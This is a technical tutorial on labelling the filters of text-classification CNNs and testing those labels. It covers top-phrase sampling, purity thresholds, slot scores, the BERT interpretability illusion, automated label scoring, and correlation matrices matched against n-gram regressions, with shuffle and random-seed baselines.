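Ayers and colleagues label filters using the output weights, the activations and the original documents. The steps below follow their method, with a few precautions added.

1. Discard filters whose pooled activations hardly vary, and rank the rest by the absolute value of their output weights.
2. Run the CNN on held-out documents and list the windows with the highest activations for each filter. Merge identical phrases, because copies of one stock phrase can fill the list.
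3. Print each phrase inside its sentence, with the window marked. Leave out the outcome and the output weight, since a labeller who knows that a filter predicts censorship will tend to find something censorable.
4. Write a short label. Consider wording, grammar and position in the document as well as topic.
5. If the phrases have nothing in common, write "no label". If they fall into two groups, write two labels.

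Some filters are easy to label from their top windows. For example, the five top windows of one Weibo filter are all 蒋超良在武, the start of "Jiang Chaoliang is in Wuhan". Labelling others requires the surrounding text. Ayers and colleagues connected the five-character filter for 病毒所 (virology institute) with the censored phrase "Wuhan virus" by reading the rest of the posts.

A label can also fit only some of a filter's top phrases. One complaints filter is labelled "reference to phone calls/voicemails", but only two of its top five phrases fit, "received a call from premium" and "i get a voice". Two others contain "derogatory", a term for bad marks on a credit report. The fifth contains "a company called", where "called" introduces a name.

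Ayers and colleagues discarded eight filters because their activations were nearly constant, but the appendix still labels all eight, with labels such as "resilience", "public health" and "action oriented phrases". A person who looks for a theme in five phrases usually finds one, so a label is weak evidence that a filter detects anything. Ayers and colleagues leave formal testing of their labels with human readers to future work.

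### Which phrases to read

Max pooling gives every filter a value for every document, even if the document contains nothing the filter normally responds to. A filter for complaints still has a highest-scoring window in a review full of praise. Jacovi and colleagues call such windows accidental, and call windows deliberate if they reach the pooled layer because they scored high. Their experiments are the main source on what text CNN filters detect.

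The experiments used small CNNs trained to separate positive from negative reviews in three datasets: 10,000 short film-review snippets, 225,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses. The CNNs had windows of two, three and four words, 10 or 50 filters, and 50-dimensional word embeddings that were tuned during training.

To separate deliberate from accidental windows, they gave each filter a threshold. They first assigned the filter to the class whose score it raises most. They then defined the purity of a threshold t as

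purity(t) = (documents with h ≥ t for which the CNN predicts the filter's class) / (all documents with h ≥ t)

where h is the filter's pooled activation, and chose the lowest t with a purity of at least 0.75. Suppose a filter for the positive class has these values on six documents:

| Pooled activation | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN predicts "positive" | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
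| Purity with the threshold here | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The threshold is 1.2, and the windows behind the last two values count as accidental.

Jacovi and colleagues tested the idea by setting every pooled activation below its filter's threshold to zero. On the film reviews, this removed about 44% of the values, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on the electronics reviews were similar. One film-review filter lost 99.99% of its values, so it had contributed almost nothing to the CNN's classifications.

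A labeller can therefore ignore phrases below the threshold, at least at first. The purity cutoff of 0.75 is only a rule of thumb. Purity measures how often a filter agrees with the CNN's own prediction, and in a CNN with many filters each one agrees less often with the joint decision, so the same cutoff would discard more phrases. Even when accuracy stays stable, discarding a small value can change a close decision on a particular document.

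### Splitting a phrase's score into word slots

Jacovi and colleagues call the ordered list of a window's word scores, one for each slot, a slot activation vector. For one filter in the electronics model, "still working perfect" has slot scores of 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62, which add up to 6.42. More than half of the total comes from "perfect".

Slot scores also make it easy to find the highest score any phrase could reach, by taking the highest-scoring word in the vocabulary for each slot. The table compares this maximum with the score of the highest-scoring phrase in the reviews.

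| Best phrase in the reviews | Slot scores | Total | Best word for each slot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poorly designed junk | 5.47, 0.97, 0.87 | 7.31 | poorly, displaying, landfill | 10.28 |
| still working perfect | 1.58, 1.22, 3.62 | 6.42 | saves, delight, invaluable | 9.00 |
| a mediocre product | 0.35, 3.11, 3.45 | 6.91 | began, mediocre, product | 8.42 |

Across all filters in the electronics model, the best natural phrases scored about 30% lower on average than the best possible ones. Part of the gap is noise. In the filter for "still working perfect", the word "crt" (a type of old television screen) has the second-highest score in the first slot. It hardly ever appears there next to other high-scoring words, so its windows rarely survive max pooling and training has little reason to correct the score. A labeller who listed the best words for each slot would be describing such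 accidents. Labels should come from phrases that people actually wrote. (Someone who wanted to mislead the CNN could do the reverse and insert nonsense phrases that push filters beyond their usual range.)

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, express each word's slot score as a share of the phrase's total, excluding the bias, and carry the shares forward to the predicted classes. Shares are convenient when all the slot scores are positive, but the raw scores are clearer when some are negative. For example, the phrase "is not good" has slot scores of 2.3, −3.4 and 2.8 in one of Jacovi and colleagues' filters. These total 1.7, so the shares are 135%, −200% and 165%.

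### One filter, two families of phrases

Jacovi and colleagues found evidence for two explanations for the rest of the gap. A filter may respond to several families of phrases that rely on different slots, and some slots may serve mainly to exclude certain words.

To look for families, they took all the phrases above a filter's threshold and clustered them by their slot scores. They used mean shift, a method that finds dense regions in the data and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. One filter in the Yelp model had two clusters, containing 83% and 17% of its phrases:

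| Phrase | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | larger |
| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 | larger |
| overall very worth | 3.84 | 1.86 | 4.22 | 9.92 | larger |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | smaller |
| go wrong pairing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.65 | 9.74 | smaller |

Most phrases in the larger cluster are an intensifier followed by a word of praise, and the last slot contributes most of the score. The phrases in the smaller cluster begin with "go wrong", and the first two slots contribute nearly all of the score. In Yelp reviews "go wrong" almost always follows "can't" or "won't", which explains why it activates a filter for positive reviews. The negation is outside the three-word window, so the labeller needs to see the whole sentence to recognise the phrase as praise.

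The three phrases with the highest totals in the table all belong to the larger cluster, so a labeller who read only those three would have written something like "strong praise" and missed the second cluster. This would affect the comparison with the regression, because "strong praise" and "can't go wrong" would match different n-grams.

Clustering by slot scores groups phrases by which slot contributes the most, so two unrelated families of phrases that rely on the same slots end up together. Clustering the phrases by meaning, using their embeddings, would separate the two families.

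### Phrases that a filter rejects

The phrases that activate a filter most can't show which words lower its score. To find these words, Jacovi and colleagues took each high-scoring phrase and looked for phrases below the threshold that differ from it by one word. They call these negative n-grams. In one electronics filter, "'m really pleased" scores 9.50 and "'m not pleased" scores 4.24. The word "not" has a slot score of −3.4, which offsets much of the 5.05 for "pleased". Similarly, "is extremely useful" scores 9.50 and "is only useful" scores 3.44.

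Some near-misses only lack a high-scoring word. To find the ones where a word lowers the score, Jacovi and colleagues removed the negative slot scores from the sum and checked whether the remaining total would pass the threshold. If it would, the phrase missed the threshold because of the negative word.

The label "words of satisfaction" would be wrong for this filter, because "not satisfied" contains such a word but does not activate the filter. "Satisfaction, unless negated within the phrase" is a better label. An n-gram regression represents the same pattern with separate weights for "not satisfied" and "very satisfied", so a person comparing the two models needs the full label to recognise the match.

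Jacovi and colleagues combine all of this in a summary for each filter. The summary lists the filter's class, its threshold (with the purity and the percentage of values above it), and each cluster with its top phrases, their slot scores and their negative n-grams. They show that readers can see patterns in these summaries that are not visible in a plain list of top phrases, but they did not test whether people write more accurate labels with them.

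### Sampling beyond the top

Even above the threshold, the strongest activations may not be typical. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined neurons in language models. A neuron is a single unit in the network and, much like a filter, has one activation per input. For one neuron that responds to science and technology, texts near the middle of its range for that topic used core technical vocabulary. Texts near the upper edge also included business themes such as subscription plans, and those near the lower edge included some sport.

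*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a procedure for broader sampling. For each neuron, it draws 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly across the top 1% of activations, sorts them by meaning into five clusters and has a language model label each cluster. For one neuron that an earlier project had marked as possibly having a single meaning, the procedure produced several labels, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the use of "a" or "an" before certain nouns. *NeuronScope* (2026) also clusters a neuron's texts before labelling them. In its example, the original label described commands for selecting fields in computer code, but one cluster contained irregular strings of letters.

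A person can label the filters of a small CNN by hand. A reasonable sheet for each filter lists the ten phrases that activate it most, ten from the middle of the range above the threshold, ten from just above the threshold, and ten from just below it. If the phrases form clusters, each cluster needs its own sheet. One sheet for each of 16 filters makes 640 phrases, perhaps a day's work.

### The interpretability illusion

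The best-known demonstration that top examples can mislead is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran about 625,000 sentences through BERT and took the 768 numbers that its last layer gives each sentence. They treated each number as one neuron and, for each of four collections of text, read the ten sentences that activated it most.

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 suggested a different simple label in each of three text collections. In questions from Quora, they all asked about the meaning of a song. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates, and in novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag. The neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across all four collections.

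They also tested whether people would find patterns where the network had learned none. Annotators saw sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Each set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a randomly weighted combination of all 768 numbers), or random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
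|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours, which have something in common even if the direction itself means nothing. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction come from a different neighbourhood in each collection.

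Some parts of BERT may still have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. It did for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs in a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four, which is far more than chance would produce.

Unlike these neurons, a CNN filter is trained to predict an outcome. But Ayers and colleagues' filters take BERT vectors as input, where similar phrases are also close together, so a filter with random weights would probably have coherent top phrases too.

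### Checking a label

The first check is to have two people label the same filters independently, without seeing the output weights or each other's labels. Comparing two free-text labels directly is awkward, since "late fees" and "penalty charges" may or may not mean the same thing. It is easier to give both people a set of new phrases and ask, for each one, whether it fits the label. Their agreement can then be corrected for chance:

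agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score, of which Cohen's kappa is the best known, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues' counts show why the correction matters. For random directions, the two annotators gave the same answer in 27 of 33 cases, or 82%. But 91% of all their answers were "yes, there is a pattern", and two people who said yes at random 91% of the time would agree in 83% of cases, so the score is slightly below zero. For neurons, they agreed in 92% of cases, compared with 73% expected by chance, which gives a score of about 0.7. The annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, from 0.56 patterns per set for one person to 1.6 for another.

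Two people can agree on a label that is wrong, so the next check is whether the label predicts the filter's behaviour. The check needs a rule, based on the label, that gives a yes or no for any document. For a filter labelled "payday loans", the rule might be that the document contains "payday loan", "pay day loan" or "payday lender". Labels such as "polite request" are too loose for a word list, so a person has to judge each document without seeing the activations.

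The test needs documents that the labeller hasn't read, so it makes sense to split the held-out documents into one half for writing labels and another for checking them. Suppose the checking half has 1,000 complaints. The rule matches 60 of them, the filter is above its threshold for 90, and 45 are in both groups. The filter is active for 75% of the documents the rule matches, which is fairly good, but the rule finds only half of the documents that activate the filter. The label is therefore too narrow, and reading the 45 it misses will show what it leaves out. If many documents fitted the label but few of them activated the filter, the label would be too broad. The test should also include near-miss phrases, which are the hardest cases.

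It also helps to include some documents from another year or source. A label that holds only for the original collection is still useful if the CNN will only classify similar documents, but it is unreliable elsewhere.

The final check is a control with random filters. The ranking of the top phrases depends only on f · u, the product of the filter weights and the window, whatever the bias and with either a sigmoid or a ReLU. A random filter therefore needs only random weights, 640 for the complaints model. The researcher lists its top phrases in the same way, mixes the sheets for random and trained filters, and has people label them blind. If they can label 14 of 16 trained filters and 13 of 16 random ones, being able to label a filter is almost no evidence of what the CNN learned. The labels for the trained filters could still be accurate, since a random filter can have an accurate label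 too. Evidence that the CNN learned something would have to come from another test, such as how well the filters predict the outcome.

### Labels written and scored by language models

Language models now do most labelling of this kind, because the networks under study have far too many features for people to read. A common target is the sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. One language model writes a label from the top texts and another scores it. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four scores:

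- Simulation: the scorer predicts the activation of every token from the label alone, and the score is the correlation with the true activations.
- Detection: the scorer decides which texts activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.
- Purity: the scorer rates how well texts fit the label, and the score measures whether the best-fitting texts have the highest activations.

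Detection is close to the rule test above, with a language model applying the label.

The scores were unstable across random draws of texts. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the scoring with new draws and measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. That share was below 0.2 for three of the scores and at most 0.35 for fuzzing. For those three scores, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores barely changed between draws, so they did not reveal the instability. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend scoring on several draws as a routine check, and papers should report the collection of texts, the sampling method and the model that wrote the labels.

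High scores also don't show that training produced the features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models. However, features in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few, while those in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact but fixed part of the autoencoder at or near random values. Labels for these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. This is similar to the 2021 result, but with language models in place of annotators.

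A scorer can sometimes pass a fuzzing test without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored fuzzing tests for features of GPT-2, an early language model. The software that built the tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the wrong examples and 1.9 in the right ones. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the wrong examples, reached an accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Another rule, which was not given that number, scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models. Chen did not find that this changed which features ranked highest, so the finding mainly concerns the level of the scores.

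Chen counts a score as evidence for a label only if it beats the best rule that ignores the label, and if a label taken from another feature doesn't beat that rule. On texts cut at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it used the real labels and at 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports a similar control, in which the best label per neuron scored 0.85 with the real labels and 0.65 with randomly reassigned ones, where chance is 0.5. Picking the best of five labels raises the score even when all five are wrong, so the control has to pick the best of five as well.

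In a sentiment CNN, swapping labels only between filters whose output weights have the same sign tests whether a label describes its own filter or just the general tone of the reviews. Shuffling labels among all the filters would make the test too easy to pass, because a label for a positive filter will fail on a negative one even if it describes only tone.

There is little reason to leave the labelling of 16 filters to a language model, but one can serve as an additional labeller. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat three language models as independent coders, compare their labels and several scores, and have people review cases that the system selects. They divide failures by cause. A better label helps when the original misses a pattern in the wording, such as a shared word ending, or misses the context, such as the topic or tone. Rewriting the label doesn't help when the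 feature's texts have no common pattern, or when two features split one concept at an arbitrary boundary. In a CNN, a filter whose phrases have no common pattern should be marked "no label", and two filters that split a concept should be grouped before anyone looks for a matching n-gram.

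## Computing and reading the feature correlation matrix

The feature correlation matrix compares the numbers that the two models compute for the same documents, so it doesn't need filter labels, which depend on someone's interpretation of a few phrases. It takes minutes to produce but is easy to misread. Two features can match perfectly and still have a low correlation, and two that respond to unrelated phrases can have a fairly high one.

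### What the matrix contains

Run both models on the same N held-out documents. For document i, let hᵢ be the pooled activation of one filter, and let xᵢ be the value of one n-gram, such as its presence or count. The Pearson correlation between them is

r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)²]

where x̄ and h̄ are the averages over the N documents. It is 1 if the two values rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in proportion as the other rises. The matrix has a column for each filter and a row for each n-gram, as in the ones that Ayers and colleagues published, and each cell contains r for one pair. Correlation ignores scale, so it makes no difference whether a filter's activations run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 50.

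Duplicate documents are worth deleting first. Otherwise, a post that a thousand people shared unchanged counts a thousand times, and any filter and n-gram that both respond to it will seem related.

Here is a small matrix with invented numbers:

| n-gram | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C | Filter D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay day loan | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| day loan company | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
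| debt collection agency | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| collect this debt | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.02 |
| credit card account | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

Column A has two high cells, both for phrases about payday loans, so filter A probably responds to that subject. The row for "pay day loan" has high cells under A and B, so two filters track a phrase that has a single weight in the regression. The four cells for these two phrases and two filters form a block, a group of n-grams and filters that all correlate with one another. Overlapping n-grams or near-duplicate filters can produce a block. A table of the correlations among each model's own features helps show which is the cause. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) computes these correlations for image networks.

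Column D is empty. Filter D may respond to something that no n-gram can express, such as a grammatical pattern or the context in BERT's vectors. It may also respond to phrases that are missing from the rows, or to so many phrases that none of them stands out. The row for "credit card account" is empty too, so the regression uses a phrase that no single filter follows.

Column C is harder to interpret because correlations of 0.50 and 0.45 could mean that the filter is only loosely related to debt collection, or that it responds to many related phrases, each of which accounts for part of its activity.

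### Five phrases that add up to one filter

Suppose a filter fires in 100 of 1,000 documents, meaning that its pooled activation is 1 in those documents and 0 in the rest. Five 3-grams, all complaints that nobody called back, each occur in 20 of those 100 documents and in no others. No document contains more than one of them.

For two yes-or-no features, the Pearson formula simplifies to

r = (s − pq) / √[p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)]

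where p and q are the shares of documents that have each feature and s is the share that have both. Each 3-gram has p = 0.02, the filter has q = 0.10, and s is 0.02 because every document with the 3-gram also activates the filter. So

r = (0.02 − 0.002) / √(0.02 × 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.018 / 0.042 = 0.43

The filter's value in every document is exactly the sum of the five n-gram values, but each of the five cells contains only 0.43, so a reader looking for strong correlations would probably pass over them. A linear regression of the filter on all five n-grams accounts for all of the filter's variance in these documents (R² = 1), while any one n-gram alone accounts for only 0.43², or 18%.

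### The highest value a cell can reach

The correlation of 0.43 was as high as it could be. Let p be the smaller of the two rates. The documents with both features are a subset of the documents with the rarer one, so s cannot exceed p. Putting s = p into the formula gives the ceiling:

r_max = (p − pq) / √[p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)] = √[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

It equals 1 only if the two features are equally common, and it falls quickly as the n-gram gets rarer:

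| Share of documents with the n-gram | Ceiling if the filter fires in 10% | Ceiling if the filter fires in 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Real 3-grams are often near the bottom of this table. Ayers and colleagues' frequency cut-off excluded 3-grams that appeared in fewer than about 50 of their 6,848 complaints. A 3-gram that appears in 50 complaints can have a correlation of at most 0.09 with a filter that fires in half of all the complaints.

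*Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) illustrates this long-known limit with records from a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. Of 199 vaccinated patients, 197 recovered, compared with 139 of 158 unvaccinated patients. The correlation between vaccination and recovery is 0.23, but given the overall rates of vaccination and recovery, it could not have been higher than 0.28. Dividing a positive correlation by its ceiling gives Cole's coefficient, which is 0.83 for the smallpox data and 1 for each of the five 3-grams above.

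Pohle and colleagues argue that the ordinary correlation of two yes-or-no variables measures how close they are to being equal rather than how strongly they depend on each other. When comparing text models, the correlation is the right measure of whether an n-gram and a filter are the same feature, and Cole's coefficient is a better measure of whether the n-gram is one of several phrases the filter responds to.

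However, Cole's coefficient is unreliable for very rare n-grams. If an n-gram occurs in only two of the 1,000 documents, there is about a 1% chance that both are among the 100 where the filter fires. Out of 5,000 such n-grams, about 50 would get a perfect score by luck.

Real pooled activations are rarely just 0 or 1. For a filter with graded values and a yes-or-no n-gram, the correlation is

r = √[p / (1 − p)] × (h̄₁ − h̄) / σ

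where h̄₁ is the filter's average in documents that contain the n-gram, h̄ is its average in all documents and σ is its standard deviation. The correlation is highest when the n-gram occurs in exactly the documents with the strongest activations. An analyst can therefore find the ceiling by sorting the documents by activation and using the average of the top share p as h̄₁. For an n-gram in 2% of documents and a filter with bell-shaped activations, the ceiling is about 0.35.

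### Regressing a filter on many n-grams

Low correlations in the matrix do not prove a mismatch, so each filter needs a second test, a linear regression that predicts its pooled activation from many n-grams at once. Even if the matrix rows are limited to the 16 phrases in the sparse n-gram model, this regression should be able to select from the full vocabulary, with an L1 penalty to keep the number of selected n-grams small.

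The measure of fit is R² on held-out documents:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)² / Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)²

Here ĥᵢ is the predicted activation. An ordinary regression on 500 random variables in 1,000 documents has an average R² of about 0.5 on the same documents. On new documents, R² would be around zero or negative, since bad predictions can have more error than always predicting the mean.

The regression predicts the filter's activation rather than the outcome, so it doesn't need labelled documents. It can use any text from the same source, so it can include phrases that are too rare to study in the labelled collection.

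Li and colleagues used the same approach to predict the units of one image network from those of another, where a unit is the equivalent of a filter. In the first layer, which has 96 units, the average prediction error was 0.170 without an L1 penalty and 0.172 with a moderate one, even though the penalty set most weights to zero. With a stronger penalty, an average of 4.7 units in one network predicted each unit in the other, with an error of 0.235. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units was enough, though the errors were larger. Many units without a single close counterpart therefore corresponded to a small group of units in the other network. The method worked poorly in the third to fifth layers, even with no penalty, and they could not fully explain why.

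For a text CNN, the number of n-grams needed to predict a filter matters as much as the fit. Five phrases that predict a filter with a held-out R² of 0.9 are a readable description of it. If the same fit takes 2,000 phrases, the filter is still close to linear in n-grams, but the list is too long for a reader to understand the filter from it. A low R² with the full vocabulary is much stronger evidence of a mismatch than an empty column in the correlation matrix.

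### Correlation that comes from the outcome

The opposite error is to treat a correlation as a match when the two features are related only through the outcome. Suppose that half of 1,000 reviews are positive. A common word occurs in 400 positive and 100 negative reviews, so its correlation with the outcome is 0.6. A filter that responds to completely different phrases fires in 375 positive and 125 negative reviews, so its correlation with the outcome is 0.5. Within each class, the word and the filter are independent.

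| | Reviews | Contain the word | Activate the filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 500 | 400 | 375 | 300 |
| Negative | 500 | 100 | 125 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 325 |

If the two features were unrelated across the whole collection, about 250 reviews would have both. Instead, 325 do, so the correlation is (0.325 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.30.

This is the product of 0.6 and 0.5, and the rule holds for any two features that are independent within each class of a yes-or-no outcome. Let π be the share of documents with outcome 1, and let dₓ and dₕ be the differences between the two classes in the average of each feature. The features vary together only because both averages shift between classes, so their covariance is π(1 − π)dₓdₕ. The covariance of x with the outcome is π(1 − π)dₓ, the covariance of h with the outcome is π(1 − π)dₕ, and the variance of the outcome is π(1 − π).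 Dividing by the standard deviations gives

r(x, h) = r(x, outcome) × r(h, outcome)

Any comparison of two classifiers should show some of this effect, because both select features that predict the outcome. The effect is small for rare phrases. An n-gram that occurs in 2% of documents, all of them positive, has a correlation of only 0.14 with a balanced outcome, and its product with the filter above would be 0.07. Common words and broad topics are more of a problem. One symptom is a checkerboard pattern when the analyst sorts rows and columns by the sign of their weights, with positive correlations wherever the signs agree and negative ones wherever they differ.

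Computing a separate matrix for each class removes the effect. In the example, the correlation is 0 within the positive reviews and within the negative ones. *Dogs aren't Cars* reports a similar problem with centred kernel alignment, a popular score for the overall similarity of two networks. If the test images cover many categories, the score mainly reflects both networks' ability to tell the categories apart. Restricting the images to dog breeds revealed disagreements between types of network that the broader set had hidden.

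In the matrix for a single class, a phrase that never occurs in that class has a constant value, so its correlations are 0 divided by 0 and their cells should be left blank instead of set to 0. Unrelated features can also be negatively correlated within a class. If two unrelated phrases each occur in 10% of posts and a censor removes every post that contains either, the correlation between the phrases is 0 across all posts but −0.90 among the removed posts, because a removed post that lacks one phrase must contain the other. The same would be true of a filter that detects one phrase and an n-gram for the other. A strongly negative cell among censored posts may therefore reflect only how the censor selected posts.

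Document length, like the outcome, can make features correlate. A longer document has more windows, which tends to raise every filter's maximum, and it is more likely to contain any given n-gram. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) regresses out the similarity among inputs before comparing networks, because that similarity makes the networks look more alike than they are. Similarly, an analyst can correct for length by regressing each feature on document length and correlating the residuals.

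### A baseline from shuffled documents

With 1,000 documents, two unrelated features typically have a chance correlation of about 0.03 in either direction. But the usual practice is to look for the n-gram most correlated with each filter, and the largest of 5,000 chance correlations would be around 0.12, or higher if many of the n-grams are very rare.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe a general correction for this. Adapted to n-grams and filters, it works as follows:

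1. Find the highest correlation in each filter's column.
2. Shuffle the documents on the n-gram side, so that each document's activations are paired with another document's n-grams. Keep all the n-gram values of a document together, which preserves the correlations among the n-grams.
3. Find the highest correlation in each column again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, for example 999 times.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles with a maximum at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

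If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real maximum, p is 0.001. Step 3 repeats the search for the best n-gram because comparing the real maximum with a typical shuffled cell would make nearly every filter look matched.

The correction can change a study's conclusions. Gröger and colleagues applied it to the claim that neural networks become more alike as they grow, even when some process images and others process text. The trend largely disappeared for scores that compare whole representations, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

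When comparing classifiers, it makes sense to shuffle documents only within each class. This keeps each feature's relationship with the class and breaks every other link between the two models. In the review example, the shuffled correlations would average about 0.30, so a correlation of 0.30 in the unshuffled data would be no higher than expected from the shared link to the class.

A low p-value shows only that a correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. With 10,000 documents, a correlation of 0.05 is five times its standard error, but the n-gram would explain only 0.25% of the filter's variance. The size of the correlation and the maximum it could reach therefore belong in the results alongside the p-value.

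### Pairing filters with n-grams

Researchers usually summarise the matrix in one number by pairing each filter with an n-gram and averaging the pairs' correlations. In many-to-one matching, each filter is paired with its most correlated n-gram, and several filters may share one. In the invented matrix, filters A and B both match "pay day loan", C matches "debt collection agency" and D matches "credit card account". The average is (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.50 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.52.

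One-to-one matching assigns each n-gram to at most one filter and selects the pairs with the highest total correlation. Giving "pay day loan" to filter A would leave B with "day loan company" at 0.30. The total is higher if B gets "pay day loan" at 0.75 and A gets "day loan company" at 0.60, even though A loses its best match. The average falls to 0.47.

Li and colleagues found that the two methods mostly agreed where correlations were high, but where they differed, one-to-one matching often gave much worse matches. They suggest this may happen because two networks divide the same material into different numbers of units. If one network has six units for faces and the other five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated unit. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which compared sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points, found nearly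 the same matched features with either method.

Many-to-one matching shows whether each filter has a readable counterpart, which is usually what matters for transparency, but a large enough set of features looks similar to anything. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) give an example of two three-unit networks that have nothing in common. Both get a perfect score against a third network, whose six units include counterparts for all of theirs. A vocabulary of 5,000 n-grams has the same advantage over 16 filters. Matching in the other direction, from n-grams to filters, reveals the imbalance because most of the n-grams will have no good partner.

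Khosla and Williams propose soft matching, in which a unit can divide its weight among several partners. All units on a side have equal weight and must use all of it, so the result is the same in both directions. This suits sets of comparable size, such as 16 filters and 16 selected 3-grams. With the full vocabulary, thousands of irrelevant n-grams would also have to be matched, which would lower the score. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026; title as listed by ML Anthology) extends the method to cases where only some units correspond.

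With any method, choosing the best pairs and scoring them on the same documents makes the scores too high. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) avoids this by choosing partners on one set of data and calculating their correlations on another. For text models, splitting the held-out documents in half is enough.

### Two CNNs trained from different seeds

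A baseline for these scores is how well a CNN's filters match those of a second CNN that differs only in its random seed, the number that determines the starting weights.

Li and colleagues introduced this comparison with four image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. Between two of them, the best-matched units in the first layer had correlations near 1 and the worst-matched had correlations of about 0.3. The share of units with no counterpart above 0.5 varied widely by layer:

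| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with no match above 0.5 | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

Li and colleagues also tried mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, so the choice of correlation probably did not cause the poor matches.

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, repeated the comparison with four newer image networks. For one, ResNet18, the average correlation after one-to-one matching ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 depending on the layer. When they replaced one network's units with random mixtures of those units, which contain the same information, the scores fell to between 0.15 and 0.58. This suggests that training tends to produce some of the same individual units, not just the same information. Untrained networks also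 matched less well than trained ones. Most of the agreement appeared during the first pass through the training images, well before accuracy levelled off. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the agreement comes largely from the images and the network design, and less from the final solution to the task.

Agreement between seeds can be much lower in language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. For each neuron, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in another version and subtracted its highest correlation with random mixtures of neurons. In the medium-sized model, this difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons. A neuron that correlated strongly with one in another version usually did so in the other versions too, so a handful of seeds may be enough to identify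 the features that recur.

Long further training does not necessarily remove such differences. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) followed 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received the same further training. In 16 pairs, the two networks came to match in accuracy but still gave different answers on an average of 3% of examples, and their internal representations remained clearly different.

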